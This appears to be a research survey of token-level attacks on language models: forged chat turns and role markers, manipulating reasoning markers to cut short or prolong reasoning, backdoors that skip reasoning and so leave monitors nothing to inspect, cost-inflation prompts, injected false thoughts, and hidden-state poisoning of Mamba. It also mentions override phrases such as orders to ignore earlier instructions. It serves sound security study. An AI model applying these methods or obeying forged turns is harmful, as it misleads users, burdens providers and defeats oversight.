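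| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Misleading content | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Other imitation markers | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

Neither kind of training gave much protection against the other kind of attack. This may explain why models that resist most plain injections still accept a forged turn, though the experiment covers one model and tests only its answers about speakers. Training on imitation markers carried over to unfamiliar marker formats, including Qwen's own. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on such examples might solve role spoofing entirely, but consider this brittle because the model may still not learn the reliable rule.

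### Shortcuts in role learning

A model can appear to track roles when it has only learned to resist known attacks. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data based on the instruction hierarchy. They gave the model a system message with rules about which requests to refuse, then added a sentence canceling those rules. A model that respects roles should ignore this sentence in a user message and follow it in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 percent of requests when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2 percent when it was in the system message. For the original model, the rates were 100 percent and 74 percent, respectively. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to reject this kind of sentence and made it less sensitive to which message contained it.

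To find out what models learn instead of roles, researchers trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples and tested it on attacks it had never encountered. In each example, the system message set a task, and the user message was text that could also be read as an instruction. The trained model resisted many attacks, but it had learned two shortcuts.

The first was to recognize instructions by the type of task. The training examples included tasks such as grammar checking, and the model followed a request to check grammar even when it came from the user and contradicted the system message. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output stayed largely the same. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the share of system prompt extraction attempts that the model resisted rose from 33 to 96 percent in one test set.

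The improved model still relied on a second shortcut, treating text near the beginning of the input as the system's. Adding a few general sentences before the main instruction reduced its accuracy on one simple attack from 100 percent to below 50. The meaning of those sentences might have distracted the model, so the researchers also inserted empty filler and, in another test, changed only the position numbers that the software assigns to tokens. The model again became less likely to follow the main instruction the farther that instruction was from the beginning.

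The role probes independently support this finding. When Ye and colleagues placed a correctly marked system prompt 100 tokens into the input of gpt-oss-20b, the probe assigned it only a 5 percent probability of being system text. Unmarked text at the start of the input scored close to 100 percent.

Wang and colleagues suspect that markers are a weak signal because so few of them appear in models' initial training. Their remedy strengthens a different signal, the position of each token. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token would normally have position *k* + 1. They assign it *k* + 1 + *d* instead and fine-tune the model with this gap. With *d* = 512, for example, a system message that ends at position 8 is followed by a user message that begins at position 521. The gap shifts every user token by the same amount, so the order within each message doesn't change.

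When trained on the original examples, Llama 3 8B resisted 62 percent of the same extraction attempts with the gap, compared with 33 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma 2 9B improved from 70 to 92 percent. The gains against attempts to hijack the task were smaller (4 and 13 points), and Llama did slightly worse on one other collection of attacks. Adjusting the markers' vectors during fine-tuning barely helped. The server assigns the position gap, so an attacker can't forge it by typing. However, Edelman and colleagues point out that the published tests of this method don't include forged markers.

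### Recognizing a speaker and obeying one

A model may identify every speaker correctly and still obey the wrong one. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with conflicting system and user instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10 percent of cases. Putting the instruction in a separate system message made the model less likely to obey it. Llama followed the same instruction 29 percentage points more often when it came first in a single user message containing both instructions. Gemma-4-31B did the opposite, following the instruction 45 points more often when it was in the system message.

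A probe on Llama-3.1's activations predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for a classifier given only the type of conflict and how the instructions were phrased. This probe detects the coming decision, not how the model represents who wrote each instruction. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues added the average of four probe directions to the activations, compliance with the system message rose from 13 to 53 percent on a smaller set of conflicts. Adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 16 percent. An accurate probe can therefore find a direction that has little influence on behavior, so the role probes' accuracy alone doesn't show that what they measure affects what models do.

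*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models from the Qwen and gpt-oss families on conflicting instructions, keeping the text fixed while varying its position, its role and the label that named its source. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72 to 95 percent followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23 to 63 percent did when they were in separate messages. Part of the 29-point drop in Llama-3.1 could therefore come from splitting the instructions between two messages, regardless of their roles, although the study did not test Llama.

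The model families also ranked sources differently. When later lines conflicted with an operator's instruction at the start, the Qwen 3 models followed the operator 6 to 17 percent of the time, the Qwen 3.5 models 12 to 42 percent, and the two gpt-oss models 63 and 76 percent. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed a policy less often when it was in the real system message than when the same words were in a labeled user message. The cause is uncertain because the chat templates also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message.

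Even a change of language can mark a boundary between instructions. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) found in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* that 12 of 13 models were more likely to obey the higher-ranked instruction when it was in a different language from the lower-ranked one, with an average gain of 3 points.

These results suggest a second way for a forged turn to work. It may make the model attribute an instruction to the user, and it also makes one message look like two, so the model is more likely to follow the later instruction over the earlier one. This is an inference, since Laddha and colleagues used only genuine boundaries. It fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that the reserved id had about the same effect on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B whether the forged turn named the system or the user.

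### Why the reserved id matters on some models

The success of look-alike text can be consistent with the large identity gaps that Zhan and colleagues measured on three open model families. Zhan and colleagues compared two encodings of the same text, while Edelman and colleagues measured how well the weaker encoding works. If an attack already succeeds in 98 percent of cases with ordinary subwords, a reserved id can add at most 2 percentage points.

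The three groups also tested different models. The evidence that look-alike text strongly affects models comes mostly from newer closed models, the gpt-oss models, and Qwen. Qwen is the only family all three groups tested, and their results for it largely agree, because Qwen3-8B responds mostly to a marker's text.

The payloads may explain some of the remaining difference. Zhan and colleagues used a short, fixed block that opened a system turn. Edelman and colleagues imitated a longer stretch of conversation and wrote the request as a user would, which adds content cues to the structural ones. But a richer payload can't explain all of the difference, because adding a false assistant reply and a user request removed the gap on Qwen3-8B but not on Llama-3.1.

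When Zhan and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, markers encoded as ordinary subwords succeeded about half as often. If other models behave the same way, those that reason more may be more vulnerable to look-alike text. This is a guess for closed models, because outsiders can't change the encoding and compare the results.

The role probe results are also compatible with the identity gap. Ye and colleagues tested whether style can override a genuine marker at the start of a message, but they didn't test a second reserved marker placed directly before the malicious instruction. None of their probe results come from the three families with large gaps.

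In terms of the two-layer model, Qwen3-8B behaves as if η were high, so imitation markers count almost as much as real ones. Llama-3.1 behaves as if η were close to 0, since imitation markers made the attack less successful than plain text did. This is an interpretation, because nobody has found such a number inside either model. If it is right, Llama-3.1 follows the reliable rule more closely, which is why the reserved id affects it so strongly. The rule is safe only as long as the tokenizer never turns untrusted text into a genuine marker.

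## How can tokens cut short, prolong or divert a model's reasoning?

A reasoning block ends only when the model writes the closing marker or reaches a limit on the total number of tokens. Text that changes the marker's probability therefore changes how long the model reasons and whether it reaches an answer.

Let *h*ₙ be the probability that the *n*th token is the closing marker, given that none of the earlier tokens was. The probability that the reasoning lasts longer than *n* tokens is then

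(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

If *h* were the same at every step, the average length would be 1/*h* tokens, so a probability of 0.001 would give about 1,000 tokens and half that would give about 2,000. Real probabilities vary with the text, but small changes still add up over thousands of steps.

An attacker can raise the probability of the marker that ends a model's reasoning, so that the model answers too early, or lower it, so that the model reasons for much longer than the question needs. The model can also end its output without writing the marker, which leaves the server with reasoning but no answer.

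*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives direct evidence of the closing marker's role. It tests versions of gpt-oss and Qwen3 that are made up of many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Switching off the experts most closely tied to the marker made gpt-oss's reasoning 365 to 1,330 percent longer on four tasks, and Qwen3's 204 to 271 percent longer. In the most extreme case, the model reasoned until it reached its token limit and gave no answer. Switching off experts requires access to the model itself, so someone who can only send text can't do it.

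Ordinary words can also prolong reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted words such as "wait" and "but" in 6,023 responses and found an average of 106 per response, more than a third of them "wait". In the 100 responses with the most "waits", the model had given the word an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. Selecting those responses partly explains the high figure, but it is also consistent with a model repeatedly rechecking points it has already settled.

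### DeepSeek-R1's empty answers

The best-documented failure of a closing marker occurs in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, came across it in March 2025 while testing whether models detect a small error in reasoning given to them. They took R1's reasoning about a math problem, changed digits in the result, and gave it to several models as their "previous thought". In word problems with one altered digit, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong result, but o3-mini did not.

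On three of the six word problems, however, R1 reasoned at length and then returned an empty answer. Giving R1 its own unaltered reasoning as a new prompt also produced empty answers, so the altered digits weren't the cause. Cui and colleagues describe the probability of this as very high but don't quantify it.

These prompts were long, sometimes over 5,000 tokens, which made the attack expensive and easy to notice. In April 2025, Cui, Cai and Wang showed in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* that R1's reasoning about plain arithmetic also worked as an attack prompt, which the earlier researchers had thought unlikely. Finding each working prompt took only 1.25 attempts on average. The subtraction prompts were the shortest, at about 2,600 tokens each, while those for multiplication and division still averaged more than 5,000.

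They then had another language model compress the prompts to about 60 percent of their original length. Compression made the multiplication and division prompts less effective but raised the success rate of the subtraction prompts to 65.33 percent, a difference they could not explain.

They also tried putting the attack text at the start of the assistant's reply instead of in the user's message. R1 then often continued the reasoning, wrote the closing marker and gave a normal answer. From this they inferred that the attack made the marker appear too early. R1 would then go straight to its final summary, and the service would file that summary as reasoning, leaving the answer empty.

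Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this explanation in May and found it was wrong. If the reasoning field contained a misfiled summary, a tight limit on the answer's length should have shortened that summary, but the limit had almost no effect. They also deliberately made R1 write the marker early. The reasoning field ended there, and the rest of the reasoning appeared as the answer. Cui and Zuo named this opposite of an empty answer "reasoning token overflow".

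Their last experiment began with the reasoning from a run that had produced no answer. When they asked R1 to continue from that text, it added nothing. When they appended the closing marker, R1 gave a coherent answer. This is the strongest evidence of the three because only the marker changed. The empty answers occurred because the marker was missing, not because it came too early. It is still unclear why a prompt full of R1's own reasoning suppresses the marker.

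Overflow probably results from a mismatch between the model and the server, much like the GPT-4 bug that Carlini found. The model can mention the closing marker in passing and go on reasoning, but the server seems to split the output at the first marker it finds. That would explain why only the first marker disappears from the output and later ones show up as text in the answer.

Cui and Zuo used overflow in an attack of only 109 tokens, about 5 percent of the length of the earlier attacks. The injected text leads R1 to write the marker almost immediately and gives it a vague, difficult problem to think about. The overflowing reasoning then takes up the space allowed for the answer. In tests on 50 questions from each of three datasets, the reply lacked the correct answer in an average of 96.33 percent of cases under the most favorable conditions. The earlier 65.33 percent isn't directly comparable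 because it counted only empty answers, while the new figure also includes wrong ones.

Overflow can also expose material that the model would have left out of its answer. Reasoning blocks tend to contain more unsafe content than final answers, and Cui and Zuo give examples in which an early marker caused such content to reach the user.

The attack has to be tailored to the service that hosts the model. The marker that caused overflow on DeepSeek's own website and API had no effect on the copies of R1 at Tencent Yuanbao and Volcano Engine, which responded to a different one. DeepSeek's published tokenizer code splits the official service's marker into eleven tokens instead of one, so either the service used a different tokenizer or its software searched the output for the characters. The official service also often exceeded a 4,000-token limit on answers, while Volcano Engine stayed within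 it. A test on one host is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both run a model of the same name.

### Triggers copied from code

An attacker who controls only a file has to influence the model's reasoning indirectly. Reasoning models often copy names from their input, for example when they begin to examine a function in a program. The most recent tokens strongly affect what comes next, so a copied name can steer the text that follows it. In *When LLMs Copy to Think*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a "copy-guided attack" that exploits this. The attacker plants a trigger in outside code, for example as a function name, and a developer then asks the model to check or summarize that code. The trigger contains no human-readable instruction.

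To find a trigger *t*, they used a version of greedy coordinate gradient, the method that also produces jailbreak suffixes. The attacker wants the model to write a target text *y* right after copying the trigger. The loss to minimize is

*L*(*i*, *p*, *t*) = −log *P*(*y* | *i* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *t* ⊕ *a* ⊕ *p* ⊕ *t*)

*i* is the user's instruction, *b* and *a* are the code before and after the trigger, *p* is the reasoning up to the moment of copying, and ⊕ joins pieces of text. The trigger appears twice, once in the code and once as the model's copy. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target, so it is 0 if the target is certain and about 4.6 if its probability is 1 percent. The formula assumes that the model copies the trigger and doesn't measure how often it does.

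Li and colleagues aimed for five effects, first under an easy condition and then under a more realistic one. In the easy condition, they optimized only the trigger in the reasoning, while the code contained a different, fixed string. A real attacker can't do this because the model writes the reasoning. In the more realistic condition, the same trigger had to appear in both the code and the reasoning.

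| Effect | Target text after the copied trigger | Reasoning copy only | Same trigger in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless repetition | One word, five times | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Early end of the whole reply | The end-of-sequence token | Succeeded | Failed |
| False refusal | The start of an apology | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Early end of the reasoning | The closing reasoning marker | Succeeded | Failed |
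| Distorted judgment | A statement that safe code is vulnerable | Succeeded | Succeeded |

The two effects that failed are the ones that require the model to write a control token. Apparently, an ordinary string can steer the model toward other words more easily than it can make the model write a control token. The evidence is thin, though, because the optimization used only one distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, and one 35-line program.

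Even the successful triggers fit only one instruction and one stretch of reasoning, and each took about six hours to find. An attacker doesn't know what the user will ask or what the model will write before it reaches the trigger. Li and colleagues estimated that finding a trigger for 25 possible stretches of reasoning would take 80 days, and that finding one that also covered 25 instructions would take more than 8,000 days, so they attempted neither. The method also needs the model's gradients, so it works only on models whose weights the attacker has.

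A trigger that needed no search was more successful. A function name made of one repeated word trapped an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 in a loop, whether the user asked it to find vulnerabilities, summarize the code or repair it. The model was using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Sampling with some randomness makes such a loop easier to escape.

### Forcing a model to skip its reasoning

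Asking a model not to reason often fails. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added such an instruction to questions for five open reasoning models. QwQ and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 never left the reasoning block empty, while Marco-o1 did so 56.2 percent of the time.

They succeeded by implanting a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They trained the models on 200 questions that ended in the trigger and had direct answers, along with 200 normal questions that had full reasoning. After training, the trigger emptied the reasoning block in 92.9 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the training method. Without the trigger, the models still reasoned at least 96.4 percent of the time. One version of the 7-billion-parameter R1 model averaged 1,487 output tokens without the trigger and 18 with it.

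This attack requires control of the model's training. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of such backdoors, also describes a later variant that doesn't, in which the attacker adds an optimized suffix to the prompt and the model answers without reasoning first. According to the survey, skipping the reasoning also defeats monitors that check it for harmful logic, because they have nothing to inspect.

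However, a model with an empty reasoning block may still reason in its answer. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used models with their official switches for turning reasoning off. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit reasoning steps in its answers to 99.9 percent of open-ended questions. Across five models, strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only replies to open-ended questions from near zero to about 40 percent, but accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

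Zhu and colleagues counted an empty reasoning block as a success, so some of their models may have moved their reasoning into their replies in the same way. An 18-token reply has little room for reasoning, but one of the 14-billion-parameter models still wrote 641 tokens on average after the trigger. Skipping the reasoning can also make an attack less effective. On Qwen3-8B, it weakens forged turns spelled in ordinary subwords.

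### Running up the cost

Prolonged reasoning can cost a provider money and slow its service for everyone else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

*C* ≈ κ(*L*ᵢₙ + *L*ᵣ + *L*ₒᵤₜ)

where the three lengths are the numbers of tokens in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and κ is the cost per token. An attacker who writes a short prompt that leads to long reasoning pays little and makes the provider pay a lot, especially if users pay a fixed monthly fee.

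Liu and colleagues trained one language model to write such prompts for others. Such training normally slows down as it succeeds, because the attacker must wait for longer replies. They avoided this delay with a small program that predicts reasoning length from the target model's internal activations in about 0.2 milliseconds. Its predictions correlated with the actual lengths at 0.75 on the model used in training and 0.56 on another.

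The prompts had at most 256 tokens and read like natural questions. Seven open models and three commercial ones (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3) produced an average of 18,759 tokens in response, six to seven times as many as for ordinary queries. In a simulation with replies limited to about 32,000 tokens, attackers who sent 10 percent of the requests used 64.3 percent of the computing time, and the service handled only about half as many ordinary requests. Each malicious request therefore used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one. Because this ratio is well above the difference in token counts, the result depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions about normal traffic and the extra computation needed for tokens in long sequences.

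A third party can also make a model reason for longer by hiding decoy problems in a page it retrieves. In *OverThink* (2025), the model works on the decoy but still gives the user the expected answer, so the user sees little sign of the attack beyond a delay or a larger bill. The largest increases in reasoning tokens were 46-fold on one set of questions and 12.7-fold in coding agents.

Other attacks use only the public interface to search for prompts that make a model use a lot of computation. *ThinkTrap*'s tests in June 2025 stopped each reply at 4,096 tokens, so they can't show whether reasoning that reached the limit would ever have ended. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most effective prompts. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) describes that algorithm as the state of the art, but instead gives the model a persona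 that encourages excessive reasoning. It tests this method on five open and commercial models.

A difficult problem lowers the probability of the closing marker because the model hasn't solved it yet, so a provider can't easily distinguish an attack from a hard question. Liu and colleagues report that detectors checking both prompts and outputs flagged only 1.6 percent of their attacks.

Attackers with access to a model can directly manipulate the tokens that prolong or end its output. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a single input vector, trained to make words such as "wait" and "but" more likely after each sentence. Placed before the input of a distilled version of R1, the vector is meant to keep the model reasoning until it reaches its maximum length. An attacker can't type this vector into a prompt, so they have to build it into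 the model as a backdoor. Poisoned training data can similarly keep a model from producing the token that ends its reply. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that poisoning less than 1 percent of the training examples was enough to make a model write endlessly whenever a trigger appeared, and that the effect survived later safety training.

### False thoughts

An attacker can change the content of a model's reasoning as well as its length. Text inside the reasoning block has unusual influence because the model treats it as its own. In one test from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers altered the reasoning of a later version of DeepSeek-R1 by inserting a first-person decision not to mention Abraham Lincoln. The model restated the decision as its own and planned a list without him. Its answer was neutral in tone and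 didn't disclose the reason.

Larger models aren't necessarily better at rejecting such text. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) placed ten jailbreak prompts in models' reasoning while the user asked harmless questions, and the smallest model in each family resisted best. When the jailbreaks were in the user's message instead, the larger distilled R1 models resisted them better than the smaller ones, so resistance to attacks in the input evidently doesn't carry over to attacks in the reasoning.

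In both studies the experimenters could write inside the block, which an outside attacker usually can't do. The attacker can still imitate reasoning elsewhere in the input, as CoT Forgery does through style alone. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tested such imitations with and without reasoning markers on large open models from 2026, including GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The effects of the markers and the writing style depended on the model. In a simulated computer network, the researchers then placed text written in the style of each target's own reasoning where agents would read it. These attacks, which had goals such as planting a backdoor in a code repository, succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. The researchers also found that stripping reasoning markers from the input was an unreliable defense.

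### Safe-thinking intervention

The same influence can make a model safer. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) puts an opening reasoning marker in the user's message, followed by a first-person statement that the model will first check whether the request is safe and refuse if it isn't. The model is then supposed to continue this text as its own reasoning.

Yang tested nine models with four kinds of jailbreak. The table shows how often greedy coordinate gradient suffixes succeeded on AdvBench requests, in percent.

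| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 73.3 | 90.2 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.6 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.8 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen (hosted) | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Doubao | 4.1 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 13.1 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The intervention worked less well on small models. AutoDAN, which evolves natural-sounding jailbreak prompts, still succeeded 97.0 percent of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model, compared with 97.1 percent without it. Some of the AutoDAN figures may be wrong, because Yang reports nearly identical success rates without the intervention for two different sets of requests.

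With the inserted text, explicit safety checks appeared in 69 percent of the Qwen3 models' reasoning, 35 percent of the distilled R1 models' and 55 percent of the hosted models'. Without it, they appeared in less than 1 percent. But Yang didn't test the same statement without the marker, so the statement's wording may account for much of the benefit. A plain request for a safe answer also reduced the success rate of the suffixes on Qwen3 8B to zero. The tests included only harmful requests, so they don't show how often the intervention makes a model refuse harmless ones.

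The method also relies on a weakness, since it works as intended only if the model treats a reasoning marker in a user's message as genuine. Anyone else who can write in that message could use the same marker to insert a different thought. A provider could avoid this by adding the text through the chat template and preventing users from supplying their own markers.

Yang concludes that reasoning makes models easier to jailbreak, and in nearly all of the tests it did. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also measured refusals of harmless requests, and its results were more mixed. Turning reasoning on left the outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. Where the outcome changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. No model consistently improved at both refusing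 harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

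## Can a few tokens erase or scramble what a model has read?

An attacker can mislead a transformer about a text but can't remove it, because the model can still attend to it. State space models such as Mamba are recurrent, so a few tokens might overwrite what their hidden state holds. Developers use these models for long documents because their computing time grows linearly with input length, while the computation for a transformer's attention grows quadratically.

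### A memory of fixed size

Mamba is a stack of blocks, 64 of them in the version with 2.8 billion parameters. Each block has its own hidden state *h*, a list of numbers that starts at zero. For each new token, the block computes

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the token as the block receives it, *A*ₜ determines how much of the old state remains, and *B*ₜ determines how strongly the new token affects the state. The block's output depends on *h*ₜ, so earlier tokens can affect it only through what the state still holds.

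Mamba computes *A*ₜ from the token. It multiplies each number in the state by a separate factor, exp(Δₜ*a*), where *a* is a negative number learned in training and Δₜ is a positive step size that depends on the token, so the factor is always between 0 and 1. If *a* is −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the old value and a step size of 3 keeps 5 percent. The token-dependent step size lets the model skip filler words and drop a finished topic, but it also gives whoever writes the next token some control over the memory.

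### Overwriting the state

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, describe how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose that every token in a short trigger shrinks the old state to at most a fraction *r* of its size, with *r* below 1. After *L* such tokens, the size of what remains of the old state *h*ₜ is at most

*r*ᴸ‖*h*ₜ‖

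With *r* = 0.3 and *L* = 6, at most 0.3⁶ of it is left, or about 0.07 percent. The trigger also writes something new. If its last token adds a contribution of size *m*, that contribution outweighs the old state once

*L* > log(‖*h*ₜ‖ / *m*) / (−log *r*)

With the same *r*, four tokens are enough even if the old state was 100 times as large as *m*.

Every token shrinks the state a little, so the attacker needs tokens with a much stronger effect. The bound also depends on the slowest-decaying entry in the state, because a trigger that clears most of the memory may leave a few entries nearly intact. Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, divides its state into parts called heads and shrinks all of a head's entries by the same factor. A single small factor can therefore clear a whole head, but the attacker has to clear many heads at once. In both versions, a side path lets each token's signal bypass the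 memory, and the theory doesn't determine how much this reduces the damage.

Le Mercier and colleagues tested the idea on Mamba's first block by building six-token triggers one token at a time. At each step they tried 1,000 random tokens and kept the one that made the block's state after a document plus the trigger most similar to its state after the trigger alone. The best trigger reached a cosine similarity of 0.997, so the state pointed in almost the same direction whether or not a document had come first. But when a genetic algorithm pushed this similarity higher, most of the resulting triggers harmed the model's recall less than simple English sentences did, so clearing the first block is evidently not enough to make the model forget what it has read.

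### How much Mamba forgets

The researchers measured recall with RoBench-25, a benchmark of 120 abstracts from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, with two true-or-false questions about each. The abstracts were recent enough that the models had not trained on them. In the main test, the prompt contains one abstract, a trigger, six unrelated abstracts and then the questions. The seven triggers use ordinary words, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, a false system notice, or a fake model reply saying its memory is empty. Each prompt has four versions, which include a warning at the start, a reminder before the questions to remember the first abstract, both, or neither.

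Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so they convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5))

A skill score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. The triggers lowered Mamba's score by an average of 62 percent. The score of Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, rose by 41 percent.

These percentages look large partly because the scores are small. Without a trigger, Mamba answered 61.5 percent of the questions correctly, a skill score of 0.23. Five of the seven triggers lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by less than 2 points, which could be due to chance. The published scores, averaged over all four versions of the prompt, imply a drop in skill closer to 46 percent, so the 62 percent figure probably describes the version with neither warning nor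 reminder.

The comparison with Pythia is also weak, because Pythia barely beat guessing and its score had little room to fall. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added SmolLM3-3B, an instruction-tuned transformer, which scored 1.000 without a trigger and 0.998 on average with one. This rules out low baseline scores as the only reason transformers seem resistant. The comparison is still uneven, because SmolLM3 has had chat training and Mamba has not, and the researchers know of no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size.

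For the six triggers whose scores are comparable, the reminder before the questions roughly doubled Mamba's average score under attack, from 0.075 to 0.147. Without a trigger, it raised the score from 0.242 to 0.275. This complicates the claim that the loss is irreversible, since later words can't restore information that the state no longer holds, so some of it must have survived. However, the reminder names the paper, which may itself help with the questions. The opening warning lowered Mamba's score even without an attack.

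### Forgetting or obeying?

Several triggers include an instruction to forget, so a lower score could mean that the model followed it. To test this, the researchers compared two nearly identical false answers written in the model's name. One stated that the text above was unsafe and had been deleted, and the other that it was safe and had been kept. The "deleted" version reduced Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points (18 fewer correct answers out of 240) and the "kept" version by 5.4 points (13 fewer). The researchers conclude that most of the effect comes from the false answer itself, not from the instruction to forget.

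The full results support this conclusion less than the chosen pair does. They include seven such pairs, and in only one of the others did the reassuring version lower accuracy nearly as much as the dismissive one. Across all seven, the dismissive versions lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on average and the reassuring ones by 1.7, so meaning matters a good deal for Mamba. A model that simply continues text might answer worse after a statement that the information is gone, even with its memory intact, because wrong answers are a plausible continuation.

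Mamba-2 provides better evidence for the role of form. The seven original triggers had mixed effects on it, and some raised its already low score of 0.117. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then proposed new triggers and used their scores to revise them. Of 95 triggers, 37 brought the score to zero, and all 37 contained a false answer. A harmless remark about the weather lowered the score to 0.083 when it was labeled as an answer, but the score was 0.175 when the same remark was labeled as the user's. A score of zero here means a loss of roughly 6 to 10 percentage points from an initial accuracy of 56 percent, rather than total amnesia.

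### Hybrid models and prompt injection

Few companies deploy pure state space models as assistants. More often, they combine state space layers with a few attention layers, which can look up what the recurrent layers have lost. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. That was enough to keep its RoBench-25 score at 0.99 or higher under all seven triggers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, matched or exceeded its clean score of 0.892 under six of the triggers and fell to 0.683 under the seventh.

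Le Mercier and colleagues argue that poisoning still makes hybrids easier to hijack. They ran a standard set of prompt injections on Jamba and two Llama models. The plain version is the injection alone. The other versions add line breaks, an order to ignore earlier instructions, a false answer to the original task, or all three before it. The table shows the attack success value, averaged over three tasks. This value runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model performs the attacker's task.

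| Text before the injected instruction | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Line breaks | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Order to ignore | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| False answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combined prefix raised the attack's success by half on Jamba and by about a quarter on the smaller Llama, but lowered it on the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers take this as evidence of a weakness specific to state space layers. However, the drop on Llama-3.3-70B comes from the "ignore" instruction, which seems to help that model detect the attack. The false answer, which damaged Mamba's recall most, raised success by 46 percent on both Jamba and Llama-3.3-70B. A false answer is also a crude forged turn, and forged turns work on transformers without erasing anything. Jamba is easier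 to hijack in this test, but the results don't show that damage to its memory is the reason.

### The end-of-text exception

One trigger did reduce Jamba, Mamba and Pythia to a score of zero on RoBench-25. It was a twelve-token sequence, found by the genetic algorithm, that included the end-of-text special token. It had no such effect on the instruction-tuned transformers in the test, SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

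Because Pythia is a transformer, Le Mercier and colleagues don't count this as a pure case of hidden-state poisoning. They suggest that the trigger both saturates the memory and exploits the token's meaning. A base model has learned to predict an unrelated document after that token. Pythia's collapse is weak evidence, since its clean score was at most 0.058 and some of the plain triggers also reduced it to zero. Jamba's fall from a nearly perfect score is much more striking, but nobody has isolated its cause.

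The token alone does not reliably erase what a model has read. Mamba-2 and Nemotron scored slightly higher with the token than on clean prompts. The researchers later traced Mamba's near-zero score with the token to a scoring error that cut off the first letter of the model's answers.

Such tokens also affect chat-trained transformers. Yu, Luo and colleagues found in *Mind the Inconspicuous* that adding several end-of-sequence tokens to a prompt moved both harmful and harmless requests closer to the boundary between refusing and complying in the model's internal representations. They call this effect "context segmentation" and use it to strengthen jailbreaks. In both cases, the tokenizer has to convert the typed marker into its reserved id.

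### A signal in the middle layers

If a trigger disturbs a model's memory, the model's internal activations might reveal the attack. Le Mercier and colleagues measured the length of each Mamba block's output vector just after a trigger. In blocks 28 to 37, longer vectors went with lower scores. The correlation was strongest in block 29, at −0.97.

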